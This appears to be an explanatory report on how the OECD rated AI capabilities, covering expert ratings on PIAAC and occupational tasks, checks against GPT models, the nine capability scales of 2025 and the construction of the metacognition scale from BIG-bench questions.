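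The OECD concluded that adding more experts wasn't worth the expense, and has relied on small groups since. The two groups gave similar results, but they weren't very independent of each other. Fifteen of the 33 new raters were graduate students, and the regular experts had recommended 13 of the other 18. The chapter on these studies has 33 outside co-authors, not counting four mathematics specialists, and they are probably the 33 new raters. Twelve of them give Hernández-Orallo's university in Valencia as their address.

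Bao Sheng (Aiden) Loe has a University of Cambridge address in the same list, so at least one of the 33 raters was probably from Cambridge. Karina Vold's address is in Toronto.

### Tasks from the workplace

Literacy, numeracy and science are a small part of what people do at work. In July 2022 the OECD asked 12 experts about practical tasks from German and American vocational exams. In Staneva's examples, a product designer had to design a new lid for a container and a cosmetologist had to give a manicure. The experts used the same confidence scale as in 2021 and ticked the steps of each task that AI could do by itself.

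The 12 raters' average confidence in AI ranged from 10% to 92%, depending on the task. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that at least seven of them agreed on nine of the 13 tasks. They thought AI could fully automate four of these and could not yet do the other five. Ratings were high for tasks that consisted of looking up knowledge and low for those that required delicate handwork. Hernández-Orallo was the most sceptical rater, with an average of 30%, while the most optimistic averaged 73%.

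Some of the ratings may have depended on how fully the OECD described the task. Most tasks with short descriptions scored higher than those with long ones. Raters gave a briefly described manicure 35% and a fully described chemical hair wave 19%. The manicure may just be easier, since it doesn't involve using chemicals near the face. But for one design task, the OECD didn't say what the object was, so it is hard to see how raters could judge whether a machine could model it. Some raters searched the internet to find out what the jobs involved.

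A second attempt in September broke nine of the tasks down into capabilities. The OECD borrowed 18 three-level capability scales from the McKinsey Global Institute and asked raters what level AI had reached on each and what level the job required. The idea was that AI could do the job if it reached the required level on every capability, but the raters found the scales confusing. The top level was often called "high human-like" performance, with no explanation of which humans, and few levels came with a concrete example such as picking up an egg. Raters also weren't sure whether to judge AI's capability in general or only the capability the task required.

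### Checking the ratings against GPT models

In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to test OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions. Both did better than the average student in reading and science, according to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 answered 35% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 40%, while students averaged 51%. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 73% in reading and 66% in science.

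Other published figures differ. An OECD article that EdCentral reposted shows AI's rating in mathematics rising from 28% in March 2022 to 46% a year later, and in science from 65% to 85%. Both accounts show AI improving in mathematics, but the size of the improvement is much less certain, at 5 points in one and 18 in the other. The choice of questions or model versions might explain the gap.

The best check on the experts' ratings comes from 16 science questions that they had rated and GPT-3.5 had attempted. The model answered 12 correctly, including all the easy ones. The experts had been confident that AI could answer 11 of those 12, and had given the other an average rating of 47%. Of the four questions the model got wrong, they had rated two as more likely than not to be solvable, though only at 55% and 62%. The OECD concluded that experts can assess current AI correctly, though they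 are uncertain about a lot.

That seems a little generous. If we count any average above 50% as a prediction of success, the raters were right on 13 of the 16 questions. Someone who predicted that AI would answer every question correctly would have been right on 12. The raters deserve credit for being least sure about the questions they misjudged. They were also rating an imaginary system that developers had adapted to the test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model, so its failure on a question would not necessarily prove them wrong.

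Direct evidence on numeracy is weaker, because PISA mathematics is a different test from PIAAC numeracy. The majority view among the 15 raters was that AI could answer 66% of the numeracy questions, compared with 57% for the average adult. But in March 2023, GPT-4 still scored below the average 15-year-old in PISA mathematics. This suggests that the pessimists judged existing models more accurately, though the optimists may have been right about what a team could build specifically for the task.

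Much of the argument had been about whether to imagine a narrow system trained for one test or a general one that was still far off. Both pictures were soon out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the specialists' ratings, and within a few months general models were answering most PISA reading and science questions. In later meetings, the experts who had rated occupational tasks said that ChatGPT handled language more fluently and with more sense of context than earlier systems, and the OECD thought it had closed some of the gaps they had identified.

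The raters did better when they looked further ahead. In 2021 the OECD asked them what AI would be able to do in 2026. In the pilot it had asked about ten years ahead, but it shortened the period because researchers regularly forecast three to five years ahead in grant applications. The raters expected AI to answer every literacy and numeracy question in PIAAC by 2026. They agreed on this even though they had disagreed about whether AI could work out a travel claim in 2021. The GPT trials can't confirm the forecast, since they used PISA and ended three years too early. But the leading models of late 2026 can deal with far harder reading and mathematics than PIAAC contains, so the forecast was very probably right, or close to it.

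### Why the OECD moved to its own scales

The OECD had hoped that experts would converge on a number. According to Baret and colleagues, the experts often agreed in conversation about what AI could and couldn't do, but their ratings differed widely, even after several rounds of better instructions. Nearly all of them believed that developers could build narrow systems for the numeracy test but could not yet build a general one. A written description could convey this agreement, but a policymaker who saw only the percentages would have thought the experts had no common view.

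Cost was another reason. The OECD wanted to repeat the ratings every few years, and each round took hours of the experts' time and a great deal of the team's. Even the small groups cost more than it had expected. The experts also often based their answers on benchmark results they happened to know, and no one could know them all, so it made sense for the team to collect those results itself.

The tests also left out some skills. As the OECD later put it, a model that beats most students at PISA may still be unable to manage a rowdy class or lay a tile on a roof. The occupational tasks were meant to cover these skills, but each required so many capabilities that raters struggled to give one answer for the whole task. The forecast for 2026 also implied that PIAAC would soon be useless for tracking progress, because a test can't measure further improvement once AI can answer every question.

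The experts who had struggled with the McKinsey scales told the OECD they would have preferred at least five levels, with clear thresholds between them and a real task to illustrate each one. They also advised against using the word "human" in the labels. The team decided to look for sample tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and the scales the team published in 2025 have five levels. It kept expert judgement for choosing and interpreting benchmark results, and for areas without any.

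## How do the OECD's nine capability scales of 2025 work?

Each of the nine scales divides AI's progress in one broad ability into five levels. Level 1 covers problems that developers solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything a person can do. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 1 robot can move cereal boxes in a warehouse from preprogrammed positions, and a level 2 robot can pick up toy blocks from a table and put them in a container. Setting a table is at level 3, unloading a dishwasher at level 4 and helping someone get dressed at level 5. The OECD judged that the best robots of November 2024 were at level 2, a result that people who know nothing about robotics can understand and dispute.

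### How the OECD built the scales

Developing the scales took about five years and involved a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists. The team first chose nine domains from human psychology. Most are familiar, such as language, vision and creativity. The exception is robotic intelligence, the ability to coordinate all the others while moving around and carrying out tasks without supervision.

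Small groups of specialists then wrote the scales. Elena Messina alone wrote the manipulation scale, and Christian Lebiere alone wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The social interaction scale had 14 authors.

Each scale's developers decided which factors make a task in its domain hard, and called these factors dimensions. For manipulation, Messina considered the movement (grasping, fastening, turning an object in the hand), the object, the surroundings, and constraints such as a time limit. How widely a robot can generalise across all of these also affects its level. The language scale has six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, whether it works with text or speech, how many languages it covers, and its abilities to draw on knowledge, to reason and to learn. The social interaction scale has seven. Three describe the situation (whether the system has a body, a memory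 of past encounters and an identity), and the other four are skills, such as reading emotions.

The next step was to write the level descriptors. Each is a short text that combines the dimensions, so a system usually has to improve in several ways at once to move up. Between levels 2 and 3 of the manipulation scale, the surroundings become more cluttered, the objects more slippery and the deadlines tighter. The OECD wanted neighbouring levels to differ in kind and not only in degree. But a machine can easily be ahead on one dimension and behind on another. A robot that could pick up a bar of wet soap, but only from an empty table and with no time limit, would meet part of the level 3 description and otherwise resemble level 1.

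The authors then looked for evidence of what AI could do at each level. Formal tests with comparable results for people and machines would have been ideal, but many abilities have none, so they used competitions and examples of particular systems as well as benchmarks. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but the experts mostly had to estimate for the upper levels.

The OECD rated AI on each scale at the highest level at which any system performed robustly and reliably. It closed the ratings in November 2024.

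Late that year, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the work. Some considered whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others assessed the scales in their own fields. The OECD used their comments to refine the beta version, and later in 2025 it published a technical report responding to early feedback. As the OECD describes the review, neither group's job included rating AI independently. Unlike the PIAAC results, the new ratings are single numbers, with no indication of how far the experts disagreed. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that the scales make sense to specialists, but it doesn't show that a different group would have chosen the same levels.

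The OECD put the draft consciousness scale in the technical report instead of the beta release, without giving a reason in the report's abstract. Of the 33 people the OECD thanks for developing the indicators, only Ryota Kanai has no byline on any of the nine published scales, so Kanai may have worked on the draft scale.

### The nine ratings

The levels below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, along with the systems the experts had in mind and the main things those systems lacked.

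| Scale | Level | Leading systems, November 2024 | What they lacked for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Robust reasoning; freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o has no body or identity; AIBO is weak at solving social problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and similar programs | Reliable handling of problems put in everyday language |
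| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program that plays board games | Adapting its work to a changing context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Dealing with unfamiliar information; judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision applications | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects; improving from their own feedback |
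| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Working in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and collaboration with people |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. It divided AI's development in each domain into major steps, with the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper levels. Level 1 is for problems solved long ago, and levels 4 and 5 are mostly for things AI still can't do reliably, so current AI was almost certain to be rated 2 or 3. If the OECD had used the same method in 2016, the AI of that time would probably have been rated 2 or 3 as well.

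The clustering therefore doesn't show that AI is about equally advanced in everything. A 3 for language and a 2 for manipulation mostly reflect where two separate groups of authors put the boundary between their second and third steps. The absence of any 5s is informative, because level 5 always means that a system can do everything people can do in that domain. The experts judged that no AI system had reached that level on any scale. If the OECD keeps the descriptors unchanged, the ratings should become more informative over time, because a move from 2 to 3 would mean that AI had learned to do specific things it couldn't do before.

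Systems higher on a scale can generally cope with a wider variety of situations, but a system at a low level can still perform well. Machines that read postcodes on envelopes are nearly perfect, yet they are at level 1 for vision because they do a single task under tightly controlled conditions. The OECD notes that AI is often faster and more accurate than people at the bottom levels.

### What the ratings rest on

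Vision has the most systematic evidence. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that did their jobs fairly robustly, and placed each on the scale. Half were at level 2 and most of the others at 1 or 3. Three were at level 4 and none at level 5. The researchers also rated 32 component abilities, such as locating an object or analysing its motion, using their own review of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. About a third of the abilities were at level 2, with a few at level 4 and a few below level 1.

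The published rating of 3 thus describes the better applications, while the typical one is at level 2. The rating also depends on setting aside the three applications at level 4, which the OECD says do not yet perform reliably enough. That is a little awkward, because the authors had chosen the sample partly for reliability. Asking ChatGPT to help rate AI was also an odd choice, but it was only one of three sources, and the sample of applications pointed to the same level without it.

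Language has by far the most tests, with thousands to choose from. Researchers usually divide the field into about 40 types of task, including translation, question answering and dialogue. Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro took half of these types and examined at least one major benchmark for each. They then used types of task to illustrate the levels:

- **Level 1:** searching the web by keyword
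- **Level 2:** working out the grammatical structure of a sentence
- **Level 3:** scoring essays and classifying texts
- **Level 4:** dialogue
- **Level 5:** describing videos, and structured reasoning that needs up-to-date knowledge

A type of task doesn't have a fixed difficulty. Researchers make their shared tests harder as systems improve, and the OECD accepts that a test's level may change as a result. The task labels can also mislead. Dialogue is a typical task for level 4, yet the models behind ChatGPT, which holds conversations, were at level 3. "Dialogue" here presumably means dialogue that meets the whole level 4 description, including good use of context and support for languages with little written material.

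Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the problem-solving scale, found between five and ten AI benchmarks for each level, along with human tests that researchers could adapt. The metacognition scale also draws on benchmark results.

Few benchmarks come close to covering all of social interaction, so the authors judged well-known AI systems on each of the scale's seven dimensions. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but limited social perception, and no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. Both were rated level 2. These examples make the scale easier to understand, but they are weaker evidence than a test. The authors warn that people tend to believe AI is responding socially even when it isn't, and expert judges could make the same mistake. The creativity scale also relies on example systems. Existing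 creativity benchmarks mainly measure how effective and varied a system's output is, which matters only at the lower levels.

Lebiere approached knowledge, learning and memory differently, by analysing how AI systems are designed and working out what kinds of information they can store, retrieve and learn. For some questions this is better than testing. If developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, we don't need a benchmark to know that those parameters won't change during a conversation. Level 4 calls for gradual learning through interaction, so this design is strong evidence against placing an ordinary language model at that level. But a system's design is much weaker evidence of how well it does what it can do. Lebiere and the OECD therefore suggest measures that researchers could develop, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has learned and how well it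 finds memories relevant to a situation.

The two robotics scales have the thinnest formal evidence. Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but most were useful only at the lower levels and none comprehensively covered level 4 or 5. Few of the available benchmarks have a leaderboard that compares systems over time. The robotic intelligence scale draws on competitions in areas such as manufacturing and space exploration, but it relies heavily on a literature review, workshops and interviews to establish what researchers thought. Robots in 2024 were so far from level 5 that better tests might not have changed the ratings much. The lack of tests will matter more if robots improve, since the OECD will have no standard way to confirm that they have reached level 4.

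### Most aspects or all aspects?

The OECD describes its rating rule in two ways. In its overview, it says that to be rated at a level, an AI system must consistently and reliably have "most aspects" of the capability described there. In the chapter on how it built the scales, it says that AI ranked at a level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. Many systems would meet only the first standard.

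The OECD adds a qualification in the second chapter that might reconcile them. It says a specific system may lack some aspects of a level, because the ratings describe the general state of the art. On this reading, a single system needs most aspects of a level, while AI as a whole needs all of them, though different systems can supply different ones. Suppose a level has five aspects, and one program has the first four while another has only the fifth. If most aspects are enough, the first program reaches the level. If one program must have all five, neither reaches it. If the OECD pools the programs, they reach it together, although neither can do everything in the description.

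The language rating, however, follows the rule of "most aspects" rather than pooling. The OECD says its experts put language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because the models reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn dynamically. It still gave them a 3 because they had most of the other aspects of that level, and it doesn't mention another system that makes up for their weaknesses.

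Even then, the result depends on which version of the descriptor we use. In the full scale, level 3 requires "some forms" of problem solving, logic and social reasoning. The shortened version in the overview describes AI at this level as having "advanced" logical and social reasoning ability. GPT-4o arguably meets the first description, but the case that it meets the second is much weaker. The complaint about dynamic learning is also misplaced, because level 3 requires only learning through fine-tuning, which means further training on new material. Continuous learning doesn't appear until level 4. Judged by the full scale, the models were probably more comfortably at level 3 than the OECD suggests.

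The OECD did not always round up in borderline cases. In its full account of the metacognition scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "generally perform at levels 2-3", but the overview gives the most advanced language models a 2. The OECD may have a good reason for treating the two scales differently, but it doesn't give one.

### The problem-solving rating

The choice of rule matters most for problem solving, where language models had a very uneven record. The OECD put them at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language, but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve, because small changes to a problem could make them fail. Depending on the rule, the same model could get any rating from 1 to 3.

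| Rule | Rating of the language model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest dimension decides | 1 | It is at level 1 for kinds of problem |
| Average of the dimensions | 2 | (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Best dimension decides | 3 | It is at level 3 for everyday language |
| Most aspects, counting only these two | 1 | Only one of the two is above level 1, and one of two is not most |

Rating a model by its weakest dimension suits an employer who wants a machine to do a whole job, because that is where the job will go wrong. Rating it by its best dimension is more useful to a researcher looking for signs of a breakthrough. Averaging, though it seems fair, is the hardest rule to defend, because the steps between levels may not be equal and an average hides the unevenness that makes the model hard to rate.

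The last row could change if we knew more. Forbus and Kyllonen's scale has four dimensions: the type of solution a problem requires, the range of alternatives to consider, the complexity of the expert knowledge, and the difficulty of turning a situation into a model that a system can work on. The OECD's two judgements about language models don't correspond neatly to these dimensions. If a model were at level 2 or above on three of the four dimensions, it would have most aspects of level 2.

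The OECD's project team gave language models an overall 1 for problem solving, which is what the weakest-dimension rule would produce. The experts took much the same view of the preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. If the language ratings had been as strict, language models might well have received a 2 there instead of a 3, because reasoning was their weak point.

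The published rating of 2 for problem solving is therefore based on symbolic AI, not on ChatGPT or anything like it. Symbolic AI is a much older approach in which programs follow explicit rules. A planner, for instance, receives a formal description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to meet a set of logical constraints. A model checker searches the states a design could reach for any that break a rule. The OECD calls such programs superhuman in well-defined areas like logistics planning.

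A delivery company's manager might write that one van is off the road again and that the school wants its order before the children arrive. A planning program could find the best routes for the remaining vans, but only after somebody had turned the message into formal constraints. A language model could understand the message but, in the experts' view, was too unreliable to trust with the routes. The company would do best to have the language model translate the message into constraints and the planning program find the routes, but the manager couldn't learn this from a rating of either program alone.

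The planners' rating of 2 is debatable. The OECD's description of level 1 mentions logical constraints, planning and scheduling, which is a fair summary of what planners do. Level 2 requires a system to combine quantitative analysis with qualitative reasoning, for example about space or time, and to predict how a situation could change. Model checkers arguably do some of this, since they explore how a system can move from one state to another. But planners also need their problems stated in formal terms, which is characteristic of level 1. If a language model is rated 1 because of its weakest dimension, a planner probably should be too.

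Creativity has a similar problem at a higher level. The rating of 3 comes from AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in chess and other board games, while the OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems. But level 3 also involves generalising skills to new tasks and integrating ideas across domains, and one of the OECD's examples is winning an argument in a political debate. AlphaZero can't do anything outside its games. In its full account of the scale, the OECD also says that recent foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) can surprise, but that most generative AI struggles to do so.

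The nine published levels are therefore a poor guide to chatbots. In late 2024, the OECD rated language models alone at 3 for language and knowledge, 2 for social interaction, creativity and metacognition, and 1 for problem solving. These ratings match the published levels on four of the six scales and are lower on the other two.

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales might serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. If the OECD kept rating the best system on each scale separately, nine specialised machines could together meet that benchmark without any of them being generally intelligent. The benchmark would work only if a single system had to reach level 5 on every scale.

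### The limits the OECD admits

Level 5 is supposed to represent human ability, but the human baseline differs between scales. It is ordinary human sight for vision, the precision and speed of a skilled person for manipulation, and the work of world-class artists and inventors for creativity, where the general population is at level 4. Most people would therefore score 5 for vision and 4 for creativity, and an AI system that matched an ordinary person in every way would still seem to be behind humans. The OECD plans either to use the same baseline throughout or to vary it deliberately. Varying it makes some sense, because a comparison with the average person is more useful for eyesight than for brain surgery, but the comparison group would then have to be clear for each scale.

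The scales also overlap. Reasoning counts towards the levels for language as well as problem solving, and social understanding appears in the problem-solving scale from level 3 upwards. Level 4 of the knowledge scale includes awareness of one's own gaps, a form of metacognition. Some of this overlap is deliberate. The researchers who wrote the social interaction scale argue that dealing with people takes language, problem solving and a body, and robotic intelligence is by definition a combination of abilities. But the overlap means that the nine ratings aren't independent evidence. If developers made language models much better at reasoning, the models could go up on several scales at once, and it would look as though AI had made several separate advances. The OECD lists overlapping capabilities among the issues to resolve in later versions, along with how to rate groups of AI agents that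 work together.

The scales differ on the level at which AI overcomes hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information as fact. The knowledge scale puts this at level 5. The language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but on the metacognition scale AI already evaluates its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD explains that the authors disagreed about how hard the problem would be to fix, and says it may harmonise the scales in future. It adds that one purpose of the scales is to remind the public that hallucination is only one of several problems AI must overcome to match people. That justifies mentioning hallucination on several scales, but it doesn't help a policymaker who wants to know whether reliable answers are one level away or two.

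The OECD also concedes that many AI researchers may disagree with its ratings and with how it distributed capabilities among the levels. When it released the beta version, it invited them to send corrections and planned a series of improvements. The first regular update was due in early 2026. The OECD also wanted a standing panel of experts, modeled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, to answer monthly surveys about capabilities that public benchmarks don't cover. Other groups would study research plans for signs of coming breakthroughs.

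The OECD's most ambitious plan was to develop tests for levels that lacked adequate benchmarks or competitions. It intended to identify those levels at a workshop in 2026 and begin developing the tests in 2027. Until such tests exist, a claim that a robot has reached level 4 for manipulation will depend largely on expert judgment.

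## How was the metacognition and critical thinking scale built?

José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen built this scale from test questions. They rated how much metacognition each question demands, then compared those ratings with how well language models answered. The scale's levels describe tasks rather than what an AI system can do, as the levels of most of the other scales do. That makes the rating easier to check than an expert's opinion, but there is little published evidence for it.

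### Three parts of metacognition

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. A student uses it when she notices that she has read a page without taking it in and goes back to the top. The OECD divides it into three dimensions: critical thinking, calibration and identifying relevant information. Jiang Chen's 2024 thesis describes what is almost certainly an early version of the scale. Chen based the three dimensions on work by Vandergrift and colleagues, who studied language learners and distinguished between knowing about strategies, about oneself and about the task.

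Critical thinking here means monitoring and adjusting one's reasoning while working on a problem. Calibration means judging how likely one is to know something. For example, many people would be unsure whether they knew what colour guitar Jimi Hendrix played at Woodstock. Researchers usually measure calibration over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Jiang Chen wanted a rating for each question instead.

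Identifying relevant information means working out what a problem gives and what it leaves out. One example in the thesis is a muddled plot summary of the film *The Return of Jafar*, in which Jasmine mistrusts Aladdin. The test-taker must say whether the statement that she mistrusts another character, Iago, is true, false or neither. The official answer is "Neither", but Jiang Chen thought it should be "False". "Neither" is probably right, since the summary doesn't give Jasmine's opinion of Iago, but the mistake is easy to make.

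### Rating the task instead of the test-taker

A demand level is how much of a given ability a task requires, regardless of who or what attempts it. A 50-kilogram barbell weighs the same for a child as for a weightlifter, and we can compare their strength by the heaviest weight each can lift. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo urged the OECD to use scales of this kind. One advantage is that a question at level 4 stays at level 4 as AI improves.

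Demand for metacognition is also different from difficulty, though the OECD says existing tests often fail to distinguish them. In the thesis, OpenAI's model GPT-4 rated the question "How often did Abraham Lincoln cut his toenails?", with "Every Saturday night" and "Unknown" as possible answers. It gave the question 1 out of 10 on all three dimensions, because almost anyone can tell that the answer is unknown. When asked only how difficult the question was, on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave it a 5.

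The OECD says the scale's demand levels make no reference to AI or humans. The prototype didn't fully meet this standard, because its instructions told GPT-4 to judge how hard each question would be for "an average respondent". Some such reference may be unavoidable for calibration, because how hard it is to tell whether you know something depends on what you know. For example, a language model trained on hundreds of articles about Woodstock may find it easy to tell whether it knows the answer to a question about Hendrix's guitar.

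One of the prototype's questions shows how a rating works. Cole is on the varsity basketball team, and the test-taker must decide which of two statements is enough to establish whether he is over six feet tall. Statement 1 says he is under seven feet. Statement 2 says every player on the team is above 6 feet 1 inch, so it is enough by itself.

The levels below are illustrative, not published ratings. They follow the rubrics in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which have levels from 0 to 5 or above for the same three dimensions.

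| Dimension | What the question about Cole requires | Illustrative level |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | Testing each statement separately and working out what follows from it | 3 |
| Calibration | Very little, because statement 2 settles the matter without outside knowledge | 1 |
| Relevant information | Seeing that statement 1 is about Cole's height but doesn't help | 2 |

The levels for the three dimensions average 2 and the highest is 3, so the overall rating depends on how we combine them. In the thesis, GPT-4 considered all three together and gave one rating from 1 to 5, without using a formula. Small changes to the question's wording can also affect the rating. If statement 2 said "most players", neither statement would be enough, and the question would probably demand more critical thinking because a careless reader would still choose statement 2.

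### How the prototype worked

Jiang Chen took 180 questions from three benchmarks in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models.

| Benchmark | Questions | What the test-taker does |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Information Essentiality | 68 | Decides which statements are enough to answer a question, as with Cole |
| Known Unknowns | 46 | Chooses between a specific answer and "Unknown" |
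| VitaminC Fact Verification | 66 | Decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither |

For contrast, the thesis used 867 questions from HELM, a general set of benchmarks. These questions covered five academic subjects, social bias and truthfulness, and weren't meant to test metacognition. If the new ratings captured metacognitive demand, they should predict which BIG-bench questions a model would get right, and predict less accurately on HELM.

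GPT-4 rated the questions with access to the correct answers. As a check, seven graduate students and researchers rated 20 of the BIG-bench questions. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means two raters put the questions in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Dimension | Between pairs of people, on average | Between GPT-4 and the average of the seven people |
|---|---|---|
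| Critical thinking | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Calibration | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Relevant information | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Jiang Chen's conclusion that GPT-4 could reliably stand in for human raters is too generous for critical thinking and calibration, and 20 questions are very few. The human raters disagreed about what the questions demanded, especially for calibration, whereas the OECD's experts had disagreed about what AI could do. The thesis recommended giving raters standard examples for each level, and the rubrics in *General Scales* later included them.

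GPT-4 also hardly distinguished between the dimensions. Its ratings on any two of them correlated at 0.77 to 0.88, so a question it rated high on one usually got high ratings on the others.

### What the ratings predicted

Jiang Chen trained a program to predict from a question's rating whether a given language model would answer it correctly, then tested the program on new questions. The main measure of success, AUC, is the chance that the program gives a higher predicted chance of a correct answer to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

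| Questions | Model answering | AUC from metacognition rating | AUC from general difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | GPT-3.5 | 0.716 | 0.679 |
| BIG-bench | GPT-4 | 0.688 | 0.707 |
| HELM | GPT-3.5 | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| HELM | GPT-4 | 0.651 | 0.712 |

(A summary table in the thesis gives 0.688 in place of 0.707, but the detailed results and the text give 0.707.)

The HELM results are what we would expect if the ratings captured something specific to metacognition. The BIG-bench results are less encouraging. The metacognition rating did better than asking how hard the question was for GPT-3.5, but slightly worse for GPT-4. With only 180 questions, either gap could easily be due to chance. For the older models that HELM had tested, the metacognition rating was the better predictor even on HELM's questions, by 0.599 to 0.573.

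The thesis also reports the Brier score, which measures how far the forecasts were from what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the forecast probability that the model answers question i correctly, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. On the BIG-bench questions, the metacognition rating scored 0.208 for GPT-3.5 and 0.218 for GPT-4, only slightly better than the 0.25 baseline.

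Within individual benchmarks, it often didn't help at all. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.693 on Known Unknowns but 0.540 on VitaminC and 0.502 on Evaluating Information Essentiality, which is no better than guessing. Jiang Chen attributes the drop to the smaller number of questions. The combined result may also mainly reflect which benchmark each question came from. Known Unknowns had only questions with low ratings, while the other two had more with high ratings. If the models found Known Unknowns easier, the ratings would predict success fairly well in the combined data even if they couldn't separate easy from hard questions within any benchmark.

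GPT-4 also rated most of the HELM questions at level 4 for metacognition, although the thesis had chosen them because they were supposed to need little of it. A question on econometrics may require more self-monitoring than it seems to. But the ratings may also reflect other kinds of difficulty, which the scale was meant to exclude.

Rating the three dimensions separately seemed to help. For BIG-G, an older family of models, three separate ratings gave an AUC of 0.744, against 0.635 for the single rating. Some of that gain may have come from a finer scale, since the separate ratings ran from 1 to 10 and the single one only from 1 to 5. The result is still a reason to wish the OECD published three levels for metacognition instead of one.

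### Level 2, or levels 2 to 3?

The OECD rates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3 in its full account of the scale, but rates the most advanced language models of November 2024 at level 2 in its overview. The lower rating is odd because OpenAI had released newer, more advanced models than GPT-4 by then.

The two ratings may use different standards of success. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 95% of level 1 questions correctly, 85% at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 35% at level 4. *General Scales* follows the usual practice in psychometrics and defines ability as the level at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success, which would put this model between levels 3 and 4. The overview requires AI to perform "consistently and reliably". If that means 80% of the time, the model is at level 2. The OECD doesn't give a percentage in either chapter.

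A 50% standard also needs an adjustment for guessing. Random guessing would get half of the Known Unknowns questions right, because each has two possible answers, but only a fifth of questions like the one about Cole, which have five.

Neither standard gives much basis for describing AI at level 5. GPT-4 rated none of the 180 BIG-bench questions at that level, so Jiang Chen estimated models' performance there by extending a straight line from their results at levels 1 to 4. If the OECD used the same ratings, it had no direct evidence from these benchmarks about the top of its scale.

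### Do the everyday examples get harder?

The OECD illustrates each level with a practical task. At level 1, a robot has to make vichyssoise, a cold soup, for lactose-intolerant guests and tell the user how long it will take. It must work out whether it can replace the cream, get the ingredients and do all the cooking with the tools in the kitchen. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to someone called Jason.

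Most people would probably rank these two the other way round. The soup is physically harder for a robot, but that shouldn't count on a scale of metacognition. Even without the cooking, the robot has to judge its own abilities, notice what it lacks and predict how long an unfamiliar version of the recipe will take. That doesn't fit the description of level 1, where the task is familiar or highly specialised and most of the details are provided.

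The file search is harder than it looks because the file might be named "totality" or "sun and moon", and the assistant has to decide how close a match must be and when to stop looking. But level 5 is supposed to involve complex trade-offs and decisions about whether to delegate a task, abandon it or improve one's own skills, whereas an assistant that can't find the file could just ask the user which one they meant.

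The examples in between don't clearly become more demanding either. At level 2, an assistant does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces unavailable products and decides when to ask the customer. At level 4, an assistant only has to work out whether it has all the attachments for some paperwork or needs to ask somebody. The level 3 example, a robot facing a door handle of a kind it has never seen, fits its description better because the robot must notice that it doesn't understand the handle and find out how it works. The OECD could test the order by asking people to rank the five examples by how demanding they are, without showing them the levels. Until it does, the written descriptions are a better guide to the levels than the examples.

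### Metacognition or a shortcut?

A model can correctly answer a question meant to test metacognition without using any. One of the Known Unknowns questions is what Barack Obama ate for breakfast yesterday, and the correct answer is "Unknown". A model could get this right by assessing whether it has the information, or by following a rule that questions about famous people's private habits have no known answer. The rule would fail if the model had just been given an interview in which Obama described the breakfast. A model that always chose "Unknown" would get questions like the one about Hendrix's guitar wrong, but such questions don't rule out subtler shortcuts.

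The OECD acknowledges that real metacognition is hard to tell from such rules of thumb, in people as well as in AI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports less confidence whenever a question looks difficult. Doing so may make the model more reliable in practice, even if it has no knowledge of itself. Some apparent improvements may also come from the wording of the prompt or from habits that work only on one benchmark.

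A shortcut that helps a model recognise its limits may stop working when the questions change. This matters even to an employer who doesn't care how the model recognises its limits, as long as it does so on the job. Researchers could test for such a shortcut with pairs of questions that look almost the same but only one of which the model can answer, such as the question about Obama's breakfast with and without the interview.

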